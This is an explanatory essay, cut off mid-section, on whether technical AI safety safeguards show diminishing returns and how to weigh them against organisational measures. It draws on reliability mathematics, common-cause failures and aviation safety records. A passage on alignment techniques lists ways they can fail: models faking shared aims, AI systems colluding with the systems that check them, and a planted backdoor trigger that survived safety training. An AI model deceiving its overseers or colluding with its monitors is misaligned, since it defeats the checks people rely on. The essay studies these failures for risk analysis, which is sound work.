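# Do technical safety measures have diminishing returns, and how should effort be split between technical and organisational ones?

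## What does it mean for safety work to have diminishing returns?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) use roughly two kinds of measures to try to keep their systems from doing harm through malfunction or misuse. Technical measures are safeguards that engineers build into the system or its equipment, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, a filter that checks its answers, an automated monitor that watches its actions, or a sandbox. A sandbox is a closed computing environment where a model can act without reaching anything outside. Organisational measures work through people and institutions, and include procedures, staffing, independent review, incident reporting, audits and regulation.

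Technical and organisational safety measures draw on the same budget. The marginal return on a measure is the reduction in risk from the next unit of money or effort. A measure has diminishing returns when that reduction shrinks as more money or effort goes into it. A common argument is that technical safeguards have reached this stage, so the next unit should go to people and institutions. The argument is older than modern AI. Transport Canada's *Background*, an undated page on aviation safety, says that better engines and navigation brought the accident rate down for decades before it levelled off. It adds that most remaining accidents have human or organisational causes, and that technology can do little more to prevent them. The department therefore recommends safety management systems, which are an organisation's formal arrangements for finding, assessing and controlling hazards.

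Diminishing returns on technical work are not enough to justify moving money to organisational work, because the return there may be even lower. Suppose that one million spent on monitors removed 9 percentage points of risk and the next million will remove only 0.9. The monitors are still the better purchase if an audit programme at the same price would remove 0.3.

### Technical and organisational measures

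The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups technical safeguards by stage into techniques for developing safer models, monitoring and controlling models in use, and supporting monitoring of the wider ecosystem after release. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists organisational factors, including the safety team's headcount and computing budget, the rewards for safety work, the judgement of leaders, and the pressure to ship products. The list also includes safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation treats risk in practice.

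Culture and management systems are easy to confuse. In *Safety Management and Safety Culture*, which draws on his experience with the oil company Shell, Hudson describes a management system as something defined on paper that auditors can check. In a safety culture, he says, people do what safety requires because they want to, and outside checking matters less.

Many safeguards are both technical and organisational. A sandbox's isolation is technical, but deciding which network connections it needs, configuring it accordingly, and checking it again after every change is organisational work. If an engineer leaves the wrong connection open, the quality of the isolation software hardly matters. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites an extreme case from another field. According to Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, the US Air Force kept the unlocking codes for its intercontinental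 missiles at eight zeros until 1977.

Researchers also divide technical from organisational measures differently. Sociology Lens' *If you want to prevent accidents at work* classes machine guards and other engineering controls as organisational, in contrast to measures aimed at the individual worker. Its author was the principal investigator of a large review of workplace accident prevention. In this report, machine guards are technical. Readers told that "organisational" measures prevent accidents therefore have to check whether the evidence comes from audits or machine guards.

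The same article endorses the hierarchy of controls, which ranks engineering controls and the removal of hazards above procedures and training. Unlike driver training, an airbag works however the driver behaves. This ranking conflicts with the argument for moving money out of engineering, unless the good engineering options have run out or become too expensive.

### Four claims under one name

People who say that safety work has diminishing returns may mean any of four things:

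- each unit of spending removes less absolute risk than the one before;
- each unit removes a smaller proportion of the risk that is left;
- measured risk has stopped falling although safety work continues, which is a plateau;
- risk cannot fall below some floor, however much anyone spends.

Residual risk is the risk that remains with the existing safeguards in place. If a system has a 10% chance of a serious accident each year, one unit of spending might reduce that to 1% and a second unit to 0.1%. Each unit removes 90% of the residual risk, but the first reduces it by 9 percentage points and the second by only 0.9. The table compares this case with two others, using invented figures.

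| Units spent | Every unit cuts risk tenfold | Every unit removes a smaller share | Tenfold cuts to the risk above a 0.5% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1.45% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.60% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.51% |

Absolute returns fall in all three columns, and in the long run they can hardly avoid falling, because a safeguard cannot remove more risk than exists. The cuts in the first column, for example, can never add up to more than 10 points. This limit applies to audits and training as much as to filters, so falling absolute returns are a weak reason to prefer one kind of measure over another. Falling proportional returns are more serious, because each further tenfold reduction in risk then takes more effort than the last. If the risk has a floor, proportional returns eventually shrink towards zero, but they can also fall without a floor, while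 the risk still approaches zero. The last two columns look similar in the early rows, and a few years of noisy accident data would not be enough to distinguish them.

Whether a constant proportional cut in risk counts as "diminishing" depends on what is at stake. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in nines. A system that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. They apply this measure to existential catastrophes, disasters that would permanently curtail humanity's prospects. If the yearly chance of such a disaster is constant, the average wait for one is 10 years at 10%, 100 years at 1% and 1,000 years at 0.1%. The first added nine therefore lengthens the wait by 90 years, and the second by 900. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that extra nines do not "suffer steeply diminishing returns".

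Their conclusion accounts for the value of a nine but not its cost. Suppose the second nine costs ten times as much as the first. Measured in expected years, each unit of money still buys 90 years. Measured by the chance of getting through the next year, the return per unit of money falls a hundredfold, from 9 percentage points to 0.09. The constant yearly chance is also a simplification, as they acknowledge, since the danger from AI is unlikely to stay constant for centuries. Still, the calculation shows that someone concerned with a single product's accidents next year and someone concerned with the survival of civilisation can look at identical figures and reasonably disagree about whether returns are falling.

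Hendrycks and Mazeika hold that no real system reaches zero risk, because of adversaries, rare situations and dangers nobody has thought of. But they add that developers can still keep adding nines of reliability, such as by going from 99.9% to 99.99%. A risk that never reaches zero can still fall below 0.5%, so their claim doesn't imply a floor at that level.

A plateau differs from the other three claims because it describes a record over time and isn't directly about spending. That record can be misleading. If a system has one serious accident per decade on average, a safeguard that halves the rate may take several decades to show in the count. Reporting practices also affect the figures. Hudson describes an oil and gas company where a considerable part of the fall in lost-time injuries came from putting injured workers on restricted duties, so that their injuries no longer counted as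 lost-time. The record for AI is even thinner. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the overall effectiveness of current safeguards as uncertain, and attributes this partly to a lack of shared measures of how they perform over time.

### More of the same, a new method, or a larger hazard

Even a well-measured plateau has several possible causes. Economists distinguish movement along a curve from a shift of the whole curve. A company that trains an output filter on more and more examples of forbidden requests moves along one curve, and after a while each new batch will probably improve the filter less. If it removes dangerous material from the model's training data instead, it starts on another curve, where the first efforts may again remove a large share of the risk.

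Diminishing returns from one method are poor evidence of diminishing returns from technical work as a whole. An aircraft maker in the age of piston engines could have found that refining them further added little reliability, but would have been wrong to conclude that engineering could do no more, because jet engines later proved more reliable. It would also be a mistake to count on a method that nobody has invented yet, so a budget has to be based on the methods available now and some estimate of what research might find.

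The hazard itself can also grow. Hendrycks and Mazeika write risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where exposure is how far people or property come into contact with the hazard and vulnerability is how easily it harms them. They intend the multiplication loosely, but numbers help illustrate it. If a new model is ten times as hazardous as its predecessor and its safeguards are ten times as good, a 1% risk stays at 1%. The better safeguards kept the risk from rising to 10%, which is a large return, but a chart of the risk would show no change. Growth in exposure has a similar effect. Transport Canada points out that an airline industry with a steady accident rate per departure will have more accidents if it flies more.

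This complication arises in practice for AI because some safety work also raises the hazard. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives the example of fine-tuning, further training that fits a model to users' preferences. Fine-tuning makes the model less likely to produce toxic language, but it also makes the model more capable because users like clever assistants. The paper therefore recommends measuring safety relative to general capabilities. By that standard, safety can decline even when a developer improves every safety score it tracks.

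### From safety valves to safety culture

The belief that technical gains run out and organisations must take over has a history in safety research. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* (Waterson, Robertson and colleagues, 2015) summarises Hale and Hovden's (1998) division of that history into three ages. In the first, from the nineteenth century to the Second World War, specialists relied on technical devices such as safety valves and machine guards. In the second, the age of human factors, they studied human error and built it into their risk calculations. The third began in the 1990s, when attention moved to management and culture after disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Later writers have added a fourth, "adaptive" age, concerned with how organisations stay safe while conditions change. *Progress towards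 the prediction of adaptation* applies this idea to British air traffic control.

The scheme shows what researchers focused on but doesn't measure how much each kind of work improved safety, and engineers kept improving machines throughout. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, accepts that the accidents forced people to look at organisations, but he doubts that anyone can assess an organisation's safety as confidently as a technical system's. If he is right, estimates of marginal returns will be less certain for organisational work than for technical work.

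The psychologist James Reason gave the third age its best-known picture. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) distinguished active failures from latent ones. Active failures are errors by pilots, drivers or control-room staff that have an immediate effect. Latent failures, such as bad design or understaffing, can lie dormant for years. He drew an organisation as a row of planes one behind another: senior decision makers, line management, working conditions, the work itself, and finally the defences. An accident needs a "trajectory of opportunity" through them all. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, the crew's oversight was the active failure. The latent failures were overwork, understaffing and management pressure to keep to the schedule.

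The planes later became slices of Swiss cheese, and an accident passes through when the holes line up. In *Good and bad reasons*, Larouzee (2020) traces the model's development over about ten years and credits John Wreathall with directly influencing it. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) brought the approach to doctors and objected that blaming individuals separates their mistakes from the system around them.

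Reason's 1990 paper contains a strong early version of the diminishing-returns argument. He wrote that layers of engineered protection had made many hazardous technologies largely proof against single failures, and that more "engineering fixes" could not solve the remaining problems. In the same sentence he ruled out the conventional remedies of human-factors specialists, and he asked for new methods of managing risk rather than concluding that the usual organisational remedies would do better. A similar caution applies to the "performance plateau" in industrial safety that the consultancy Arthur D. Little reported. According to its *Organisational Learning and Safety*, companies reached this plateau while investing in procedures, training and management systems as well as technology.

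Reason cited an analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984, in which the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations found 387 root causes. Human performance accounted for 52%, and the largest part of that was deficient procedures or documentation. Operators started only about 8% of the total. This supports his argument that most of the trouble began before it reached the control room. But design and manufacturing faults still accounted for 40%, and a cause's share of past accidents does not show how much effort removing it would take.

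The layered picture also illustrates defence in depth, the use of several safeguards in the hope that one stops what another misses. This is most reassuring when the safeguards fail independently. A common-cause failure is a single cause that defeats several safeguards at once, and *Swiss cheese model*, from AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, describes such failures as distressingly common in medicine. For example, a hurried technician mislabels an X-ray, a hurried surgeon misses the mistake, and staff rush the final check of where to operate. The shared cause here is organisational, but it could equally be a technical flaw shared by several safeguards.

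### How the idea reached AI safety

Hendrycks and Mazeika brought much of this vocabulary into AI research in 2022, including defence in depth and safety culture. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, published a year later, has a full section on organisational risks. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems, and on studies of organisations that run aircraft carriers or nuclear reactors with few disasters. The Swiss cheese picture is now standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has four layers, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026): training, deployment, monitoring after deployment, and the resilience of society. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) contrasts such layering with the search for one extremely dependable technique, and discusses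 failures that several techniques share.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) object that the Swiss cheese model treats failures as random, when accidents can arise from interactions between components that each work to specification. They want AI developers to pay far more attention to incentives, dissent and rushed work. They also warn against treating culture as a component that can be installed with a predictable effect on risk, which makes it awkward to budget for safety culture as though each unit of it reduced risk by a known amount.

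The case for organisational work also rests on a different premise in AI than in aviation. Transport Canada and Reason turned to organisations because engineers had made the equipment so reliable. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* calls organisational factors especially important for AI because the technology is unreliable and poorly understood. That may be a good reason to spend on people and institutions even if technical returns have not fallen, and technical work on such a technology could still bring large gains.

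## Why might each further technical safeguard buy less?

Even for a technology as immature as AI, each unit of technical work may remove less risk than the last. Testing finds the frequent faults first, a new safeguard tends to miss some of the same cases as the old ones, and some harm has causes that technical work doesn't address. A short formula describes each effect and helps show when it should not occur.

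### Finding and fixing faults

Suppose a program contains a fault that causes an average of *r* failures per hour of use. Engineers test the program and remove the fault behind each failure. The chance that this fault survives *t* hours of testing is e^(−*rt*), where e is about 2.718. Only a surviving fault can cause failures later, so after *t* hours of testing it adds *r*·e^(−*rt*) to the expected failure rate.

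That product is tiny for a frequent fault, because testing has almost certainly exposed it, and for a very rare fault, because it hardly ever causes a failure. Its derivative with respect to *r* is e^(−*rt*)(1 − *rt*), which is zero at *r* = 1/*t*, where the product is largest. After 1,000 hours of testing, the worst fault is therefore one that causes a failure about once in 1,000 hours. A fault at this rate contributes 1/(e*t*), the most any fault can, so *N* faults together contribute at most *N*/(e*t*). *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) derives this bound. To use it, an engineer needs an estimate of how many faults the program had at release, but not how often each one causes a failure.

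With 100 faults, the bound is 0.037 failures an hour after 1,000 hours of testing and 0.0037 after 10,000, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times the testing. Each further hour lowers the bound by less, both in absolute terms and as a percentage. Another 1,000 hours halves the bound for a program that has already had 1,000 hours, but lowers it by only 9% for one that has had 10,000.

Four invented faults show how this happens. The figures are expected failures per million hours of use.

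| How often the fault causes a failure | Before testing | After 1,000 hours | After 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 hours | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Once in 1,000 hours | 1,000 | 368 | 0.05 |
| Once in 10,000 hours | 100 | 90 | 37 |
| Once in 100,000 hours | 10 | 9.9 | 9 |
| All four | 101,110 | 468 | 46 |

The first 1,000 hours remove more than 99% of the expected failures, nearly all of them by exposing a single fault. The next 9,000 hours remove only 422 more per million, and the rarest fault probably remains after all 10,000.

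The bound is a worst case, which a program can reach only if all its faults have the same rate. If the fault rates are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over five orders of magnitude, Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that the failure rate is about a quarter of the bound. They also compared the bound with records from real systems. In one generation of telephone switching equipment, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the predicted minimum. This comparison is a weaker test than a forecast would have been, because they set *N* at one and a half times the number of faults already known.

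The failure rate may fall faster than a bound that falls as 1/*t*. If a fault strikes *r* times an hour on average, its expected contribution to the failure rate falls exponentially once testing has run well past 1/*r* hours, and the same is true of a group of faults with similar rates. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, explain that a large program's failure rate nevertheless tends to follow *k*/*t*, where *k* is a constant, because the program contains faults with many different rates. Once testing has removed the faults that strike once in 1,000 hours, those that strike once in 10,000 hours cause most of the remaining failures. An earlier review of faults in IBM's mainframe operating systems had found this pattern.

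On this account, each tenfold increase in testing removes about the same number of faults, roughly 2.3*k*. If *k* is 10, going from 1,000 to 10,000 hours of testing removes about 23 faults, or one for every 390 hours or so. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 hours removes another 23, or one for about every 3,900 hours.

For a while, a program's reliability can grow more slowly than the time spent testing it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give figures from testing a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Nearly twelve times the testing had made the system less than four times as reliable. They call this a law of diminishing returns and report that they saw it consistently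 in their own work. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Ordinary testing would find few of these faults, though each matters very little as long as people keep using the system in the same way.

The derivation can also apply to weaknesses in an organisation. An incident-reporting scheme that corrects each weakness after it has caused an incident will also correct the weaknesses that cause incidents most often first. If the formula is a reason to expect falling returns from testing, it is also a reason to expect them from this kind of organisational work.

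### When the fault-finding model breaks down

Bishop and Bloomfield assume that engineers correct a fault as soon as it causes a failure, that the correction doesn't affect other faults, and that people keep using the program in the same way. They also examine what happens when each assumption fails. For example, if engineers need ten failures to find each fault, the bound is ten times higher.

A bad repair can also add a new fault. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that if the repair took place at time *c*, the new fault can contribute at most 1/(e(*t* − *c*)) to the failure rate, so further testing eventually brings it under control. Littlewood and Strigini are more cautious about safety-critical systems, because nothing limits how much a bad repair can raise the failure rate in the meantime. Confidence in the repair has to come from running the system for a long time without a failure. The two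 positions are compatible, since the first concerns the long run and the second concerns the period just after a change, but the second always applies to a system that its developers change every week.

The problem is probably worse for AI models. Developers often correct a model by training it further, which can also change behaviour unrelated to the fault. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained language models to produce insecure code and found that the models then misbehaved in many other areas. Developers usually choose corrective training more carefully than that, but the result shows that training on a narrow task can have broad effects.

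The bound weakens when a program's use changes, because hours of testing in one setting provide little evidence about how it will perform in another. Bishop and Bloomfield expect failures to jump whenever people start using a program in a new way, then decline again. The telephone equipment appears to have followed this pattern, with failures becoming more frequent as companies installed it at new sites. The long-run bound recovers if the same uses recur, but not if users keep inventing new ones, as they do with general-purpose AI.

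Brady and colleagues describe a related experience from commercial software. A testing team improves a program quickly and soon reaches diminishing returns, but when it passes the program to another tester, that person often finds several important faults straight away. The first team's methods were finding few new faults even though plenty remained, so Brady and colleagues recommend that different testers work at the same time rather than one after another. Technical work that looks exhausted to someone setting a budget may only need a second group of testers, so the remedy is partly organisational.

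The formula fits deliberate attacks even less well, because the rate *r* measures how often ordinary use reaches a fault, whereas an attacker searches for one. An attacker who finds a fault that ordinary users would meet once in 5,000 years can trigger it on demand and tell others how. A low rate of accidental failure is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe from misuse. But developers can search deliberately too. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, may find in an afternoon a fault that ordinary testing would not have found in years. An hour of testing then achieves much more than the formula implies.

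Work that prevents faults doesn't follow the curve either. The bound is proportional to *N*, the number of faults at release, so a design method that halves *N* halves the bound at every later time, without extra testing. Bishop and Bloomfield see this as a numerical justification for safety standards that require careful production and limit complexity.

### How low a failure rate can anyone prove?

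Testing is used to show that a system is safe enough, as well as to improve it. Showing this becomes hard long before the system is as safe as it can be made. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement in civil aviation that catastrophic failure conditions occur less than once in 10⁹ hours of operation. They note that this still leaves a chance of about one in ten that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will suffer at least one such failure over 30 years.

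If a program has run for *t₀* hours without failing, and an engineer had no opinion about its reliability beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini show that the engineer should put the chance of another *t* hours without failure at *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of lasting another 1,000 is therefore only one half. To have an even chance of lasting 10⁹ hours, the program must already have run for 10⁹ hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years on a single machine. An engineer who claims a million hours after a thousand-hour test must have believed most of the claim before the test started.

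Many copies running at once accumulate operating hours faster. The Bell system's telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, and the company could know this because so many were in service. This evidence arrives only after deployment, which is acceptable for telephone switches but not for a system whose first failure could kill many people. Computers are also now cheap enough to simulate very long tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, welcome this but point out that the test itself may be flawed, for example if the program that judges the answers isn't completely trustworthy. They also correct readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what can be proved, explaining that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and shifts as technology changes.

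Evidence about good working methods is limited in the same way. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in a row, there is still about an 8% chance that the next product falls short. So a company can't get round the limits of testing by showing an auditor that it followed its procedures. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini add that there was still little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices improve the chances of success.

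A further safeguard can reduce risk even when the reduction is too small to measure. Cutting the chance of a disaster from one in a million to one in ten million may be excellent value, yet no feasible test could distinguish the two figures. Managers who fund only measurable improvements would see a plateau and might cancel work that was still reducing risk.

### Adding safeguards that miss the same cases

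Developers can also leave existing faults alone and add another safeguard to catch their effects. Suppose each safeguard misses 10% of dangerous cases, and harm follows only if all of them miss. If the safeguards are independent, two together miss 1% of cases, three miss 0.1% and four miss 0.01%. Each new safeguard removes 90% of the remaining risk, so proportional returns don't fall.

Common-cause failures change this. Reliability engineers often represent them with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each safeguard's misses come from a cause that defeats every safeguard at once. If one safeguard misses a proportion *p* of cases, the proportion that all *n* miss is approximately

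β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ.

Adding layers shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. With *p* = 0.1 and β = 0.1, at least one case in a hundred gets through however many layers there are.

Safeguards can also fail together in ways the beta factor doesn't cover. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, another probably will too, even if nothing connects the programs. The last column of the table gives an example. Nine cases in ten are easy, and each safeguard misses 5% of them. The tenth is hard, and each safeguard misses 55% of those. The average miss rate is again 10%.

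| Number of safeguards | Independent | A tenth of misses shared by all | One case in ten is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 3.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 1.68% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.92% |

Both kinds of dependent safeguards do far worse than independent ones, but they lead to different decisions about adding a fourth. With a shared cause, the fourth safeguard removes less than 0.07 percentage points and is hardly worth adding. With hard cases, it removes 0.76 points, because each safeguard still has some chance of catching a hard case. Telling the two situations apart requires looking at the cases that got through, because three safeguards could perform ten or more times worse than hoped in either one.

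The beta-factor formula also suggests that making existing layers more independent can still help considerably when adding a fourth would help little. With three layers and a miss rate of 1.07%, halving β lowers the rate to 0.59%. Engineers might do this by giving the monitor its own power supply or by building it on a different AI model from the one it watches.

### Programs written separately that fail together

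The best-known test of independence comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a few ordinary programs can form a very reliable system. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether the versions do fail independently.

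Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 acceptance tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

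Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), an article on the blog The Shape of Code. Eight versions failed together on two cases. Some pairs failed on almost the same cases. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on all 323 of those cases. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been about 0.3.

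About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Several students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but goes wrong with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was not at fault and suspected that people make similar mistakes on the difficult parts of a problem. They also suggested that testing may remove the errors unique to each programmer and leave the shared ones. In that case, careful testing of individual safeguards would reduce *p* while raising β.

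The experiment involved one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other programs. They also stress that it shows only that N-version programming is less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method criticized the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says some of them described it inaccurately.

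Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used the same specification and produced 69 programs, a third each in Pascal, Python and Rust, of which 48 passed the acceptance test. The *Shape of Code* article reports 426 joint failures on a million cases for Pascal, where independence would predict 6, compared with 424 against 57 for Python and 424 against 6 for Rust. The AI programs failed less often than the students' programs, but in two of the three languages their failures coincided to an even greater degree. The counts may be nearly equal because much the same difficult inputs caused failures in every language, in which case switching languages added little variety. The result matters for any developer who hopes that several AI systems will check one another's work,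 though it still concerns the same radar problem.

### Shared weaknesses among alignment techniques

AI alignment techniques are methods for making a system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. Nobody has run them against a million common test cases, so Leonard Dung and Florian Mai compared them by argument instead. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, they set seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them:

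- developers or governments are unwilling to accept the cost of safety, such as a less capable product;
- AI capabilities grow extremely far or in sudden jumps;
- models learn early in training to pretend that they share human aims;
- AI systems collude with the systems that check them;
- narrow training spreads misbehaviour to other areas, as in the insecure-code experiment;
- judging an answer is about as hard as producing one;
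- models carry the lessons of safety training into new situations in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the better-rated ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers against written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
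| Debate | Two models argue opposing sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then trains stronger ones on the results | 2 |

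Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the techniques that fit most easily into the way companies now build models. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, so a developer who combines them gets less protection than three independent safeguards would provide. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model. Human feedback, training on well-behaved examples and training against attacks could all fail to remove that behaviour, even in combination.

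Other pairs are more promising. Debate should expose a deceptive model but could fail through collusion, and representation engineering has the opposite strength and weakness. Together they cover nearly everything on the list except dangerous generalisation. This justifies researching the combination but not yet relying on it, because nobody has shown that debate works in practice or fits into the training of a leading model.

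The ratings are judgements, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. Some are also inconsistent. Their table rates iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the discussion they say it may be prone to both. A count of conditions also doesn't measure how likely each one is, so nobody can calculate β from it. The analysis gives good reason to doubt that the three feedback techniques fail independently, but it doesn't show how much a further technique would reduce risk. It also leaves out monitoring, evaluations and governance, which Dung and Mai think could be valuable because they work differently.

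A less reliable technique can add more protection than a better one if it fails in different circumstances. Suppose a filter misses 10% of dangerous requests. If we add a second filter that misses only 5%, but the first filter misses all of those too, 5% still get through. If we instead add a monitor that misses 20%, independently of the first filter, only 2% get through. Organisational measures can help in the same way. A human reviewer who overlooks a fifth of the problems may add more than another excellent filter, so long as the reviewer doesn't rely on the filter's verdict.

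### When layers are worth having

Shared failures are a reason not to expect too much from layered safeguards, but adding layers can still be worthwhile. In the beta-factor example, the second safeguard still cuts the miss rate from 10% to 1.81%. Dung and Mai argue that developers have little choice but to combine several techniques, because no single known technique is reliable enough for catastrophic risks.

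Layers work best when disagreement between them triggers a safe response. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples. The Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps with two separate programs, and if their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected and the pilots could land with backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Neither design required working out which program was right. An AI developer can copy this arrangement where refusing a request or pausing a task does no harm, but not where stopping halfway is dangerous. The arrangement also gives no protection when both programs produce the same wrong answer.

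Voting requires more reliable components. If three independent components each give the wrong answer 10% of the time, a majority of them is wrong 2.8% of the time. If each is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time, so voting makes the result worse. Knight and Leveson argue more generally that redundancy improves reliability only if the components are good enough to begin with, and that extra components can reduce it because there is more to go wrong.

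Each further safeguard also has drawbacks, which add up while the extra benefit shrinks. If every safeguard wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests, independently of the others, four safeguards together block nearly 8%. Users who find a product obstructive put pressure on its developer to loosen the safeguards. The best number of safeguards may therefore be lower than it would be if only dangerous requests mattered.

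An attacker needs only one success and can choose where to try. If 1% of harmful requests slip past every layer, and an attacker sends 100 that succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one gets through is 63%. An attacker who learns from each attempt will do better by moving towards the cases that all the layers miss, which in effect raises β. Another layer that misses the same cases would help little, whereas limiting attempts or closing the accounts of people who keep trying would directly reduce the attacker's chances.

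### The risk that technical work leaves untouched

Returns can fall even if engineers never run into rare faults or shared failures. Suppose a system carries 10 percentage points of risk, of which 8 come from technical causes and 2 from organisational ones. Engineers find a way to cut the technical part tenfold, and then do it again. After *n* such cuts the total is

8/10ⁿ + 2.

The first cut lowers the total from 10 points to 2.8, a reduction of 7.2 points, or 72%. The second lowers it to 2.08, a reduction of only 0.72 points, or 26% of what remained. Both cuts remove the same proportion of the technical part, but that part was much smaller by the second cut. No technical cut of this kind can bring the total below the 2 organisational points. Amdahl's law applies the same arithmetic to computing, where speeding up one part of a program can never save more time than that part takes.

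Meanwhile, the organisational share of the risk rises from 20% to 71% and then to 96%, although the organisation is no more dangerous than before. Transport Canada has observed that most remaining aviation accidents have human or organisational causes, as one would expect after decades of good engineering.

The risk that a safeguard leaves untouched can also be technical. Brady and colleagues consider a program that combines well-tested components with newly written code. Using reliable components helps, but the new code soon accounts for most of the failures, and making the components still more reliable then achieves little. The remedy is to test the new code, and a manager who moved the money to safety training instead would have misread the plateau. Similarly, when better filters stop reducing an AI company's risk, the remaining risk may come from weak computer security or an unreliable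 monitor, which are also engineering problems.

The calculation adds the two kinds of risk together. That is correct if either kind of failure can cause harm alone, as when an engineer leaves open a network connection that bypasses a sandbox, however good the sandbox is. In Reason's account of accidents, however, several defences have to fail together. For example, if harm requires both that a model attempts something dangerous and that the staff ignore the alarm, the probabilities multiply. If the model makes such an attempt 50% of the time and the staff ignore the alarm 20% of the time, the risk is 10%. Making attempts ten times rarer reduces it to 1%, and doing so again reduces it to 0.1%. The staff's failure rate sets no floor on the risk, and a tenfold improvement in their response would have reduced it as much as a tenfold improvement in the model.

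A figure such as "20% organisational" is hard to interpret because real systems contain both kinds of accident. An investigator who assigns each accident to one cause will count some as organisational that better engineering would have prevented. This is the reasoning behind the hierarchy of controls. If a sandbox blocked every connection by default and refused to start when an unapproved one was open, it might remove half of the 2 organisational points. After the first tenfold technical cut, that would lower the total from 2.8 to 1.8, a bigger reduction than the second tenfold technical cut achieves.

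The technical part may also rise again after a cut. If a more capable model brings it back up to 8 points, the next tenfold cut would again remove 7.2 points.

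## Did safety level off in aviation and other industries?

In the 1990s and early 2000s, safety specialists in several industries reported that accident rates had stopped falling. People who want to move money from technical to organisational measures often base their case on such reports. But the reports express as much disappointment with training, procedures and blame as with technology, and flying has become several times safer since they appeared.

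### Reports of a plateau

Arthur D. Little's "performance plateau" comes from *Organizational Learning and Safety*, an article by two of the firm's consultants, Stricoff and Yanowitz. They wrote that US industry had seen no sustained fall in its major-accident rates since 1982, and that European regulators reported a similar pattern. In their account, companies made progress in the 1960s by controlling physical hazards. Governments wrote minimum standards for those controls into regulations in the 1970s, and safety management systems then brought further gains. The companies whose safety performance levelled off had kept investing in all of these, so their experience can't show that technical returns fell faster than organisational ones.

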